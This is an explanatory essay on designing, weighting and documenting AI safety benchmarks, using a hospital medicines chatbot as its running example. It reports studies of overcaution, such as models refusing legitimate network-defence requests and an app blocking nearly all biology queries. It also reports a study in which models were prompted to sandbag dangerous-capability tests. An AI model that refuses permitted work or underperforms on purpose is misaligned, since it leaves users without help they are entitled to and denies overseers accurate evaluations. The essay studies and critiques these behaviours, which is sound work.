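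Exposure also has a break-even point, at about 0.05% of conversations. Model A would be the better choice if emergencies were rarer than that. If the hospital found six emergencies in 3,000 old messages, the 95% interval for their share would run from about 0.07% to 0.44%. That whole interval is above the break-even point, so the uncertainty would not change the choice.

The number of test items might change the hospital's choice. Model B needs to be at least 3.2 percentage points better than model A on emergencies to make up for its other failures. With 50 independent emergency scenarios per model, the 95% interval for the observed 12-point gap would run from about −1 to 25 points. With 200, it would run from about 5 to 19, which is entirely above the 3.2 points needed. More items on abusive replies would make no practical difference, so the hospital should have its clinicians write emergency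 scenarios instead.

### Needless refusals

A scorer that treats every refusal as safe gives needless refusals a severity of zero. In NOHARM, Wu and colleagues tested that assumption by including an imaginary adviser that recommends nothing. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases. All 24 AI systems in the main comparison did better, with rates from 2.9% to 24.6%, and more than 80% of severe errors were omissions. In these cases a doctor had already decided to ask a specialist, so withholding advice will do less damage in a general medicines chatbot.

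Measured refusal rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical benchmark, counts only explicit refusals that contain no useful information, and reports a refusal rate of 0.06% for GPT-5.4. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how users and professionals experience refusals in mental health conversations, also counts replies that steer the user to a different subject. A person in distress may find such a reply no more helpful than a flat refusal. *OR-Bench* (2024), the first large benchmark of needless refusal, with 80,000 prompts, called refusal "a false binary" because a model can also help in part.

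*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from students who were defending computer networks in an official competition, so every request was legitimate. Counting vague, generic help as refusal, the paper found that the models refused 12.2% of all requests and 43.8% of those about making systems harder to attack. The models refused requests that mentioned the user's authorisation more often (21.8%) than those that didn't (11.6%), possibly because attackers often make the same claim. The three models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. The uneven pattern is a better reason for concern, because the overall rate alone would have hidden the refusal of nearly half the requests of one important kind.

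Newer models can do much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on both harmful requests and legitimate requests about sensitive subjects.

| Version of Claude Fable 5.1 | Harmful requests answered harmlessly | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.67% | 0% |
| Consumer app, with its standing instructions | 99.53% | 0.34% |

The app's instructions prevent almost five harmful answers per 100 harmful requests and cause about one needless refusal per 300 legitimate ones. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the mix of requests the app receives. If legitimate requests outnumber harmful ones by 100 to one, the instructions cause 34 needless refusals for every five harmful answers they prevent. They are then worth having if a harmful answer is more than about seven times as bad as a needless refusal, which it usually will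 be. In a medicines chatbot with 60,000 legitimate questions and 100 abusive ones, the ratio is 600 to one, and a harmful answer would have to be roughly 40 times as bad as a needless refusal to justify the same instructions.

Those tests also left out the separate filters that Anthropic runs around the model. For an earlier version, Fable 5, the filters caused most of the trouble for medical users. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because misuse could be catastrophic. In Anthropic's own testing, an August 2026 update reduced these blocks by about 85%, and the improvement extended to everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results.

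Users whose requests were blocked got an answer from a less capable model, which harms them less than getting no answer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the less capable model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. A hospital should use the set that matches the service it will run, and should test that service with all its filters switched on.

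Making a particular model stricter will usually make it less helpful, but a buyer can choose between models, and some are better than others at avoiding both too many refusals and too few. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant correlation between harmful compliance and needless refusal across 72 models (−0.10). Needless refusals averaged 11.9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 33.5%. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline to answer questions when the supplied documents are not good enough, seems to support the common view that refusing too much and refusing too little are two ends of a trade-off. GPT-4o declined needlessly 62.8% of the time and missed only 4.3% of the cases in which it should have declined, while o4-mini's figures were 17.8% and 21.5%.

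### Objections to a single total

Adding up weighted harms lets small harms to many people outweigh a grave harm to one. In the chatbot example, 1,000 needless refusals equal one missed emergency. Hospitals make such trades whenever they decide how many nurses should answer the telephone, but some people will object to any ratio because they think no number of inconveniences could justify leaving someone with a heart attack untreated. The objection is stronger for harms that violate a right, such as disclosing a patient's messages or giving worse advice to one ethnic group. A patient whose privacy the hospital has breached can fairly reply that shorter waiting times for others don't justify the breach.

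The total also doesn't show who bears the harm. If dialysis patients had 100 of model B's 2,000 dosing conversations and received 60 of its 120 wrong doses, the total would be the same as if the errors had been spread evenly. Severity ratings can also hide differences between groups. Yu and colleagues cite research in which demographic groups rated the same model responses differently; men, for example, found them less toxic than other participants did. A majority vote on severity could therefore discard the view of the people most exposed to the harm.

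Rare catastrophes also make the formula hard to use, because the expected value depends heavily on outcomes that nobody has enough data to estimate. A calculation by Yu and colleagues shows how easily the estimate can go wrong. They estimated what a medium-sized chatbot platform might owe each year for copyright violations by multiplying a benchmark failure rate of 0.6% by the share of relevant requests (1%), the chance that a violation leads to a claim (0.2%), 3.65 million queries and $31,591 per claim. The result is about $14,000, which they round to the order of $10,000. But $31,591 is a typical award, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, and an expected value requires the average. If awards follow the bell curve that their figures imply on that scale, the average is around $400,000, because a few awards run to millions. Expected liability is then closer to $180,000. They present their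 figure as an illustration of baseline exposure and say that it would be far higher under severe assumptions. A hospital would make the same kind of error if it put the typical consequence of a missed emergency into the formula when a few are fatal.

Harm may not rise in proportion to failures either. Yu and colleagues give the example of extremist content, where twice as many failures could do much more than twice the damage as the material spreads. They also discuss the objection that AI failures emerge from interactions between people, institutions and software, and so don't have stable probabilities to multiply. They answer that nuclear power and aviation face the same difficulty. Engineers in those fields use such estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest contributors to risk, then add safety margins and qualitative analysis. This supports using the formula to find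 out that emergencies matter 1,000 times as much as abusive replies, but gives little support for approving a model because its total was 15,810 and the limit was 16,000.

Finally, somebody has to choose the weights by judgment. A plain average doesn't avoid this choice, because it gives every failure rate the same weight. In the chatbot example, equal weights imply that one abusive reply is 20 times as bad as one wrong dose, because dosing questions are 20 times as common, and few people would defend that ratio.

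### Minimum thresholds, groups and ranges

A minimum threshold prevents a model from making up for a grave failure with good results elsewhere. It suits harms that violate rights or are too severe to trade off, and it doesn't require deciding how much of one harm equals a given amount of another. But thresholds can rule out every model. If the hospital allows at most 10% missed emergencies and 5% wrong doses, model A fails the first limit and model B fails the second. The hospital should then keep both limits and consider narrowing the use. It could deploy model B and send all dosing questions to pharmacists, who would have to handle 2,000 messages a month.

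Within the limits, the hospital should report results for each group that might fare worse. *HealMed* found that GPT-4o explicitly refused only 0.44% of medical questions across nine languages, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. With 400 responses per language, those two languages accounted for about 14 of its 16 refusals. GPT-5.4 had about two refusals in total, so this gap has nearly gone, but an overall rate would not have revealed it in either model. Small groups need more test items than their share of the population would suggest, because a sample of 500 messages that mirrors the hospital's patients would contain only about five from a group that sends 1% of the messages.

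For harms that the hospital is willing to trade, it can use ranges of weights instead of single values. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) takes this approach to choosing how an AI judge should reach its verdicts, by calculating the loss under a grid of assumptions about how costly each kind of error is. In the chatbot example, the difference between the models' expected harm is

$$H_A - H_B = 24\,s_E - 40\,s_D - 2{,}400\,s_R - 9\,s_A$$

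where the severities are those of a missed emergency, a wrong dose, a needless refusal and an abusive reply. Model B is better whenever the difference is positive.

Suppose the hospital's clinicians and patients can't agree on exact ratings, but all of them rate a missed emergency between 200 and 1,000, a wrong dose between 20 and 100, and a needless refusal between 0.1 and 1, with an abusive reply fixed at 1. Model B wins under most combinations of these ratings. Model A wins only when the rating for emergencies is near the bottom of its range and the ratings for wrong doses or refusals are near the top of theirs. If everyone agrees that a missed emergency rates at least 268, model B wins under every remaining combination, so the group doesn't need to settle its other disagreements.

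If the choice still changes within the range, more precise test results may not help, because the disagreement is about values. The hospital then needs a person or committee with the authority to choose the weights, and it should publish those weights along with the result they produced.

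## How adopting a benchmark changes behaviour

Vendors have no reason to change anything when one hospital chooses its chatbot with a private set of tests. But if a national health service publishes the same tests and buys whichever model scores best, vendors will try to raise their scores. They may build better models, but they may also train on material that resembles the test, or submit many versions and report only the best. Researchers, advertisers and lawmakers respond to popular benchmarks too. The benchmark itself causes these effects, whichever model a hospital deploys, and they are the closest AI equivalent of what Messick meant by the consequences of testing.

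### Training towards the test

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law is now better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

In the hospital's dosing example, suppose a pilot finds that models fail on patients' messages twice as often as on the benchmark. A vendor can lower the benchmark failure rate by teaching its model more pharmacology, which will probably lower the rate on patients' messages too. The vendor can also train the model on thousands of exam-style questions, which may halve the benchmark failure rate while barely changing the rate on patients' messages. The twofold difference measured in the pilot would then no longer hold, even though nobody had cheated.

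Schools provide good evidence because researchers can compare a test that carries consequences with one that doesn't. In 1996–97, Chicago's public schools began holding back pupils who scored poorly in reading and mathematics, and putting low-scoring schools on probation. The economist Brian Jacob used individual pupils' records to study the results in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005). Scores on the high-stakes test rose sharply compared with the district's earlier trend and with other large Midwestern cities. But younger pupils did no better on a state test without such consequences, and an analysis of individual questions suggested that the gains on the high-stakes test came from test-specific skills and greater effort. The state test result covers only younger pupils, so it does not show that all of Chicago's gains were specific to the high-stakes test. Teachers also shifted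 time away from science and social studies, and schools placed more pupils in special education.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which a language model was fine-tuned on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. As the site's share of a fixed amount of fine-tuning data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the same kind of prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Other tasks benefited little. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, objects that ArenaHard has only 500 items and an AI judge, so the experiment does not show that a model would gain as much with human voters. That is fair, but the experiment does show that a developer can more than double a benchmark result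 without a comparable improvement elsewhere.

A model's training data may also include the test itself. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre review about 110 publications on the weaknesses of benchmarks. They describe a 2023 check in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems that a programming competition site had added before 5 September 2021, but none of those added later. This suggests that the model had memorised the earlier problems. Developers seldom help outsiders detect overlap between training and test data. A 2024 study that the review cites found information on this overlap for only nine of 30 models.

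Goodhart's law describes a tendency whose strength varies. Recht and colleagues found little sign of it on ImageNet, even after years of competition. One likely reason is that ImageNet competitors mostly trained on a fixed set of photographs. But language model developers choose their training data, which can include almost anything on the internet.

### Choosing which score to publish

A developer can raise a model's score on Chatbot Arena without extra training. Singh and colleagues combined records of two million contests on the site, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the site let developers test unreleased models under anonymous names and publish only the result for the version they released. Meta tested 27 such variants in March 2025, just before it launched Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March, and academic laboratories tested none.

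The benefit comes from taking the maximum of several noisy measurements. If $\hat{s}_k$ is the measured score of variant $k$, and a developer tests $N$ equally good variants, then for $N \geq 2$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat{s}_1, \ldots, \hat{s}_N)\big] > \mathbb{E}[\hat{s}_k]$$

The gain from picking the highest-scoring variant depends on how much the measured scores vary. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of an Arena score is around six points. If errors are normally distributed, the top score among 50 equally good variants would be roughly 14 points too high. LMArena's own estimate of the gain is about 11 points. That is small, since a model with an 11-point lead should win about 51.6% of its contests.

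Singh and colleagues suggest much larger gains, but their figures are unreliable. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another, although testing more variants under the same assumptions cannot produce a smaller gain. Both figures come from a simulation, and LMArena points out that the result depends on the assumed spread of scores.

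The tests on the real site are more informative. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each, so chance could explain the difference. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though their margins of error also overlap slightly.

Chance differences disappear as new votes arrive after a release. But if voters really prefer one variant, its advantage will last, and LMArena considers this a good thing because a benchmark should help people find the best model. Whether it is good depends on what the voters can judge. A visitor comparing two answers about medicines may prefer the more confident one, and the variant that wins may give no safer doses. (Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere,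 which competes with the companies they criticise, and LMArena is defending its own product.)

LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test variants, subject to capacity. The site, now called Arena, has since tightened some rules. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, a model tested before release has only a preliminary score until enough fresh votes come in, and developers who list a model early must confirm that the public version will be identical. Singh and colleagues had also asked the site to publish every result permanently and to cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time, but developers can still test several private variants and withdraw any of them. The new rules therefore deal with lucky scores but don't prevent a developer from searching for the variant that voters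 like best.

### Where research effort goes

A popular benchmark also affects which problems researchers work on. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how concentrated machine learning research was on particular datasets, using 26,691 papers in 133 task areas. For each area they calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality:

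$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of times papers used dataset $i$, $n$ is the number of datasets, and $\bar{x}$ is the average number of uses. With a correction for small samples, a value of 0 means researchers use all datasets equally, and 1 means they use only one.

After adjusting for the size and age of each area, the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, and the median reached 0.60. An area has a coefficient of 0.60 if its five datasets account for 55%, 25%, 10%, 5% and 5% of uses. With shares of 48%, 22%, 15%, 9% and 6%, the coefficient would be about 0.49. The increase was noticeable but not dramatic, and it was weaker in language research. The data end before chatbots became popular, so they show how concentration can grow but not how strong it is in 2026.

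In the median research area, researchers had created 62.5% of the datasets in use specifically for their own task, but papers relied more on a few well-known datasets from elsewhere. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation evaluated their models on datasets made for image generation. Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of all uses. Four of the eight leading face recognition datasets received all their funding from companies, the US military or the Chinese government. Koch and colleagues don't regard such influence as wrong in itself, but these funders may value privacy less than the people in the photographs do.

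Concentration on popular datasets matters more when they don't represent what people need, which was often the case in medicine, according to a 2023 study that Eriksson and colleagues describe. The study compared the tasks clinicians wanted AI for with the available benchmarks, and found no benchmarks for the most urgently requested tasks. A developer who followed the benchmarks would therefore have worked on other tasks.

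Raji and colleagues argue that the problem is worst for benchmarks presented as measures of general ability. ImageNet's creators described it as an attempt to map "the entire world of objects", and GLUE's creators presented their set of language tasks as a test of general-purpose language understanding. Raji and colleagues compare such benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. The museum's rooms hold odd collections, such as things that can tickle you, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

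Raji and colleagues argue that any dataset is finite and reflects somebody's choices, often of whatever material was easy to get. They add that people can check a benchmark for a narrow task against its intended use, for example by comparing a speech recognition test with the speech that a system will have to transcribe. A general benchmark for "language understanding" corresponds to no particular use, so researchers can improve a score for years without knowing what they have achieved. Raji and colleagues cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who complained that legions of researchers had competed to classify irises and mushrooms in standard datasets with no apparent effect on botany or mycology.

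AI models have become far more general since Raji and colleagues criticised reliance on a few benchmarks in 2021, so that reliance evidently did not stop developers from building broad systems. But the critique still holds as a warning about what a high score shows. For example, a hospital cannot infer from a high score on a "general" benchmark that anyone tested the model on doses for children.

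### Scores in research, sales and launch decisions

In September 2024, Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people, eight in research, eight in product roles and three in policy, about how benchmark scores affected their work. The interviewees in research described the most direct pressure. One said that if a paper "doesn't beat the benchmark, it won't get published", and a PhD student described the goal in academia as pushing the number higher.

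In companies, a falling score often had more influence than a rising one. A scientist who developed safety benchmarks said that colleagues had worked late to replace a version of a model after it scored worse than expected. A research engineer said that a very poor result could be a "hammer blow" to a project. This pressure benefits the public when the benchmark covers a serious harm. But a harm that no benchmark covers cannot lower a score, so it creates no such pressure to fix it.

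The interviews give conflicting evidence on whether companies launch products because of good benchmark scores. A software developer had never seen a launch decided by a benchmark result. The safety scientist, however, became "very nervous" when people said that a benchmark result made a model ready to launch. The researchers interviewed nineteen people, found partly through personal recommendations, so the interviews cannot show how common either experience is.

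Eriksson and colleagues describe how companies use benchmark scores to attract customers and investors. They cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Sellers can also present a safety score as proof that a product is safe, even when the score mostly tracks general capability. A buyer who accepts that claim rewards the seller for improving the score, whether or not patients benefit.

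The review describes many such problems, but it can't show how common they are. Eriksson and colleagues started with the paper by Raji and colleagues, followed citations from there, and kept publications that were mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks. They would therefore have found few studies of benchmarks that worked well.

### Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

When lawmakers refer to benchmarks, scores can also determine a developer's legal duties. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Evaluators assess high-impact capabilities with technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. The law also presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations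 (basic arithmetic steps).

The Commission considers the criteria in Annex XIII when making that decision. As adopted in 2024, the annex covers the model's size, training data, training computation, results on benchmarks and other evaluations, and number of users. Developers of models in the class must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

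Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems but did not change Articles 51 to 55, which contain the classification rule and the duties that follow from it. It also did not change Article 15, under which the Commission encourages the development of benchmarks for the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems.

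Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets no benchmark score that automatically classifies a model as having systemic risk, although a score on a reasoning test may contribute to that classification. Its only numerical threshold is for training computation, which developers can calculate before they test the model. This limits the pressure to manipulate scores, but a computation threshold has its own weakness. Eriksson and colleagues note that newer techniques can produce stronger models with less training computation.

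A developer usually wants a high score to impress customers, but when the score also affects how a model is classified, the developer may want a low one to avoid extra duties. Deliberately underperforming on a test is called sandbagging. In a 2024 study described in the review, researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while maintaining their results on harmless ones. The study shows that sandbagging is possible, but it doesn't show that any developer has done it to avoid regulation. Regulators should still be more suspicious of a low score on such a test than customers would be of a low score on a sales page.

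### Why the field keeps shared benchmarks

Critics of benchmarks rarely want to abolish them, because having no shared benchmark can be worse. A vendor that chooses its own test can choose one that its product passes. Before the US government began its FERET programme for face recognition in 1993, only a few developers reported results on a common set of images, so nobody could make informed comparisons between their methods.

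Koch and colleagues list several advantages of shared benchmarks. A well-funded institution can pay for a dataset that everyone uses, which makes it easier for others to enter the field. Researchers can agree quickly on whether a method is an improvement, without waiting for slower review. Some concentration is also healthy, because people are more likely to find a benchmark's faults when many of them use it. The practitioners Hardy and colleagues interviewed made similar points. One researcher said the job would be impossible without benchmarks, and another said a public dataset attracts technical people to a problem. If a health service published a good benchmark of children's dosing questions, it could attract technical people to that problem and so benefit patients.

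### Hidden items, rotation and retirement

The most common remedy is to keep test items secret. When NOHARM's creators trained two models on its published cases, testing on the hidden cases revealed it. But secrecy doesn't prevent a developer from training on similar questions, and it stops buyers from reading the items to see what they cover. Secret items can also leak during testing. Singh and colleagues point out that developers who run their own models for Chatbot Arena can collect every prompt the site sends them. A vendor could likewise collect a hospital's secret questions if the hospital sent them to the vendor's servers, unless a contract prevented the vendor from keeping them.

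Regularly replacing a benchmark's items limits how much a leak can inflate scores. Testing GPT-4 on newer programming problems, for example, exposed its apparent memorisation of older ones. But scores from different years may not be comparable. The rebuilt ImageNet test was harder than the original, even though its makers had followed the same procedure. An organisation that missed such a change in difficulty would wrongly conclude that its models had got worse.

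Retiring a benchmark is harder because people want to compare new results with old ones. Eriksson and colleagues note that MMLU remained in use despite years of criticism. One software developer told Hardy and colleagues that many of its questions were irrelevant or wrong. Getting people to use a replacement is also hard. A study of 3,765 benchmarks found that only a small minority had become widely used. Article 51 of the AI Act at least requires the Commission to supplement benchmarks and indicators when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

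Eriksson and colleagues are unsure how well such remedies work and how widely developers will adopt them. Evidence from NOHARM and the programming problems shows that hidden and new items can reveal training on the test, but not that they lead developers to build safer models.

A group of hospitals that shares a benchmark could replace some of its hidden items each year and run last year's model on both the old and the new ones. Suppose that model fails on 3% of the old items and 5% of the new. The new items may be harder, or the model may have seen the old ones in training. In either case, the hospitals should compare this year's candidate with last year's model on the new items. If the candidate fails on 4% of them, it is probably better, provided there are enough items to tell 4% from 5%. A hospital that compared the 4% with last year's published 3% would wrongly conclude that the candidate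 was worse and reject it.

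## Benchmark documentation that states its value choices

A hospital that joins such a group in the group's third year took no part in choosing the benchmark's items or setting its thresholds. It can rerun the benchmark, but the score will reflect other people's decisions about which harms matter and how much. Unless somebody wrote those decisions down, the hospital can't tell whether it agrees with them.

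### Where values enter a benchmark

Yu and colleagues audited in detail the documentation of AIR 2024, the benchmark behind the refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku discussed earlier. The table lists five choices the benchmark's creators had to make and the value judgment in each.

| Choice | What AIR 2024 does | Value judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms to include | Takes its categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies | A harm counts if a government or a company has written it down |
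| Whose judgment labels the answers | GPT-4o grades them; its agreement with human graders was 0.86, where 1 is perfect | Those graders can stand in for everyone affected |
| Where the line lies | A refusal scores 1, an ambiguous answer 0.5 and harmful compliance 0 | Refusing is the best possible response |
| How to combine the results | Reports the share of answers that score 1 | Severity and exposure don't affect the total |
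| Which errors cost more | An ambiguous answer lowers the total as much as a harmful one | Hedging is as bad as helping |

The last row is easy to miss, because a three-point scale looks more careful than pass–fail. If $n_1$ of $n$ answers are refusals and $n_{0.5}$ are ambiguous, the headline figure and the average score are

$$\text{refusal rate} = \frac{n_1}{n}, \qquad \text{average score} = \frac{n_1 + 0.5\,n_{0.5}}{n}$$

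Suppose a benchmark scores a refusal as 1, an ambiguous answer as 0.5 and a harmful answer as 0. Two models each refuse 80 of 100 requests, but one answers the remaining 20 ambiguously and the other answers them harmfully. Both have a refusal rate of 80%, but their average scores are 0.90 and 0.80. Two ambiguous answers lower the average as much as one harmful answer, so readers need to know which figure is reported.

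Majority votes can hide disagreement over labels as well as severity. If five people label each answer, a 5–0 vote and a 3–2 vote both go into the dataset as "safe", even when the two dissenters were the only patients on the panel. In their checklist, Bean and colleagues therefore ask creators to describe their raters' demographics and to use metrics that preserve variation in subjective labels.

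The right way to combine results also depends on who will use them. For their demonstration benchmark on American teenagers and mental health, Yu and colleagues multiplied each model's shortfall by severity and by estimated use. In scenarios about suicide attempts that led to injury, the total burden for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that for Claude Sonnet 5, although both models gave substandard answers 12.5% of the time. The totals differ because the calculation assumes that ChatGPT has 59% of use and Claude 3%. The estimated numbers of interactions differ by a factor of 20, more than the burdens do, so the burden per interaction is about one and a half times as high for Claude Sonnet 5. A health ministry deciding which company to approach first needs the total, but a clinic choosing a model for its own patients needs the burden per interaction. Yu and colleagues warned that the totals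 are illustrative and published their inputs, so readers can work out the burden per interaction, which they couldn't do from a ranking alone.

### From datasheets to benchmark cards

AI researchers first standardised documentation for data. Datasheets for datasets record where data came from and what it is suitable for. Model cards describe a trained model's intended uses, evaluation and limitations. *Data Cards* (2022) added the argument that documentation is a product, which its writers should design for the people who will read it.

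A benchmark needs more documentation than a datasheet provides because it includes a scorer and a recommended way to interpret the result as well as the data. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) proposes a template that covers these and has fields for known limitations, out-of-scope uses, differences between demographic groups, and the harm that could follow if a model does badly. Creators can also record which demographics they considered and how they resolved disagreements between annotators. A collection of such cards can expose gaps across the field. When Sokol and colleagues mapped more than 130 benchmarks to published lists of risks, they found many for bias and few for effects on jobs.

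A template doesn't guarantee useful answers. In the template's own example card for BBQ, a test of social bias, the entry for limitations reads "Limited to certain social bias categories and US English". The mention of US English helps a hospital with many Spanish-speaking patients see that it needs another test, but the entry doesn't identify the missing categories. The entry for out-of-scope uses, "Deploying models without addressing biases", is sensible advice about models but doesn't describe any misuse of BBQ.

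### What current checklists ask for

In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues compiled 46 good practices for benchmarks from published research and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and model users. They then scored 24 benchmarks on each practice, giving 15 points for following it fully, 10 for following it partly, 5 for mentioning it without following it, and 0 otherwise. They regard an average of 10 as reasonably good. Benchmarks averaged 10.7 for design, 10.1 for documentation, 9.7 for maintenance and 6.1 for implementation, which includes whether outsiders can rerun the results. MMLU had the lowest overall score, 5.5, and GPQA scored 11.0, but developers were reporting results on both side by side without mentioning the difference in quality.

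Several of the practices concern values. Creators should describe how people should and shouldn't use the score, discuss the benchmark's limitations, and document their normative assumptions about what is good or bad. *BetterBench* leaves out positionality statements, in which creators explain how their own background may have influenced their work, to avoid pressuring anyone to disclose sensitive personal information. That is a fair concern, but creators can protect individuals and still report useful background, such as that all the raters were American physicians.

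The scoring counts every practice equally, which its designers acknowledge is a weakness. Eighteen of the 46 practices concern documentation, so a benchmark that followed 17 of them perfectly but omitted normative assumptions altogether would still average 14.2 out of 15 in that category. The designers also warn that their assessment cannot establish whether a benchmark suits a particular use.

Bean and colleagues end their checklist by asking benchmark creators to justify construct validity. Creators should connect the benchmark to real applications, give reasons for their choice of tasks and metrics, compare the benchmark with similar ones, and discuss its limitations and design trade-offs. A typical trade-off is between cheap multiple-choice questions and more realistic free-text ones. This can be a value trade-off as well as a technical one, because small clinics can afford a cheap test,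 while an expensive one may protect patients better at the few hospitals that can run it.

In a worked example, Bean and colleagues apply the checklist to GSM8K. They credit its creators with explaining how their arithmetic problems improve on earlier collections, but recommend adding a discussion of how such problems relate to logical reasoning in general. They also suggest that creators publish the completed checklist as an appendix and explain every item they skipped. These explanations let a reader tell a deliberate choice from an oversight. In Cizek's terms, though, the checklist is mostly about what scores mean, and it doesn't cover who suffers if a score is wrong.

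Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, do ask about that. They extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers and condensed them into a reporting framework, and they also run a website that displays part of this information for existing benchmarks. The framework's most relevant fields for value choices are these:

| Field | What creators should report |
|---|---|
| Normative assumptions | Ethical or safety assumptions behind the items, metrics or decision rules |
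| Positionality | Social, cultural or political commitments that could have affected the design |
| Link to decisions | Which decisions the results inform, and which results should trigger which action |
| Audience and boundaries | Who should use the results, for what, and which uses to avoid |
| Consequences | How scores relate to real outcomes, including severity and affected groups, and where that link is uncertain |
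| Design trade-offs | How cost, feasibility and competing kinds of validity influenced the design |
| Aggregation | Weights, differences between subgroups, and errors that cost more than others |
| Re-evaluation | Events that should prompt a review, such as a change in the systems tested |

If a benchmark's creators filled in all eight, the newly arrived hospital would have most of what it needs. The website offers much less, with fields for a benchmark's audience, limitations and out-of-scope uses, but none dedicated to normative assumptions, the unequal harms of different errors or the actions a result should trigger. Its designers left these out deliberately because evaluators seldom fill in new forms. The website relies instead on published information, much of which a language model extracts into benchmark cards. In the default view for non-specialists, the summary notes cover only what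 the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

### How often creators disclose their choices

Creators admit to uncertainty in general far more often than they identify what their benchmark leaves out.

| Information given | Share | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Some acknowledgement of uncertainty | 94% | 210 safety benchmarks |
| A justification of validity | 53.4% | 445 language-model benchmarks |
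| A basis for definitions or proxies in established frameworks, regulations or social standards | 38% | 210 safety benchmarks |
| The risks left out | 34% | 210 safety benchmarks |

The 53.4% comes from Bean and colleagues. The other figures come from Yu and colleagues, who describe their counts as indicative because they coded the papers by hand. The 53.4% reflects a loose standard, since it includes papers in which researchers only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The 94% consists mostly of disclaimers. Creators lose nothing by adding a general disclaimer, but if they name a risk they excluded, critics can cite it.

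*Evaluation Cards* reports a much lower figure, a median completeness of 10.7% across 635 benchmarks, or about three of 28 fields for the typical benchmark. This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because it reflects the website's coverage as much as what creators wrote. Only 211 of the benchmarks had a matching benchmark card for the website to draw on, so many fields for the other 424 may be empty because nobody had yet extracted the information.

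Model cards have been around for longer, and their record suggests what to expect. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 Hugging Face model cards from October 2022. Developers had filled in the training section in 74.3% of cards but the limitations section in only 17.4%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% of cards covered limitations, and nearly nine in ten of those sections contained disclaimers such as "not intended for production". *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that only 1,925 of the 6,758 datasets on the same site in July 2022 had a non-empty card.

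### An entry that a deployer can act on

The table below contains two versions of an entry for AIR 2024, written for a hospital considering a chatbot. Both are illustrations, not the benchmark's official documentation. The specific version uses facts from the audit by Yu and colleagues, except for the review date, which is invented.

| Field | Vague version | Specific version |
|---|---|---|
| Intended decisions | Supports the assessment of model safety | Shortlisting models by how often they refuse requests that the source regulations and policies prohibit; choosing categories for closer testing |
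| Decisions it should not support | Should not be the sole basis for deployment | Approving a chatbot for patients; certifying legal compliance; predicting behaviour in long conversations, since each test is a single exchange with the model alone |
| Harms left out | May not cover all risks | Needless refusals; manipulation that builds up over several messages; anything missing from the 24 source documents |
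| Weights | Results are aggregated across categories | None for severity or exposure, and ambiguous answers count as failures; apply your own weights to the category results |
| Dissent among labellers | Humans validated the automated judge | Agreement between GPT-4o and human graders was 0.86; no analysis of who the graders were or where they disagreed, so have patients and clinicians grade a sample |
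| Review date | Will be updated periodically | 1 June 2027, or sooner if GPT-4o becomes unavailable or a source regulation changes, as the EU AI Act did in July 2026 |

An entry isn't worth reading if every line would be true of almost any safety benchmark, as in the vague version. With the specific version, the hospital would know to use AIR 2024 to narrow down its candidates, write its own test of needless refusals, and ask patients to grade some answers before trusting the judge.

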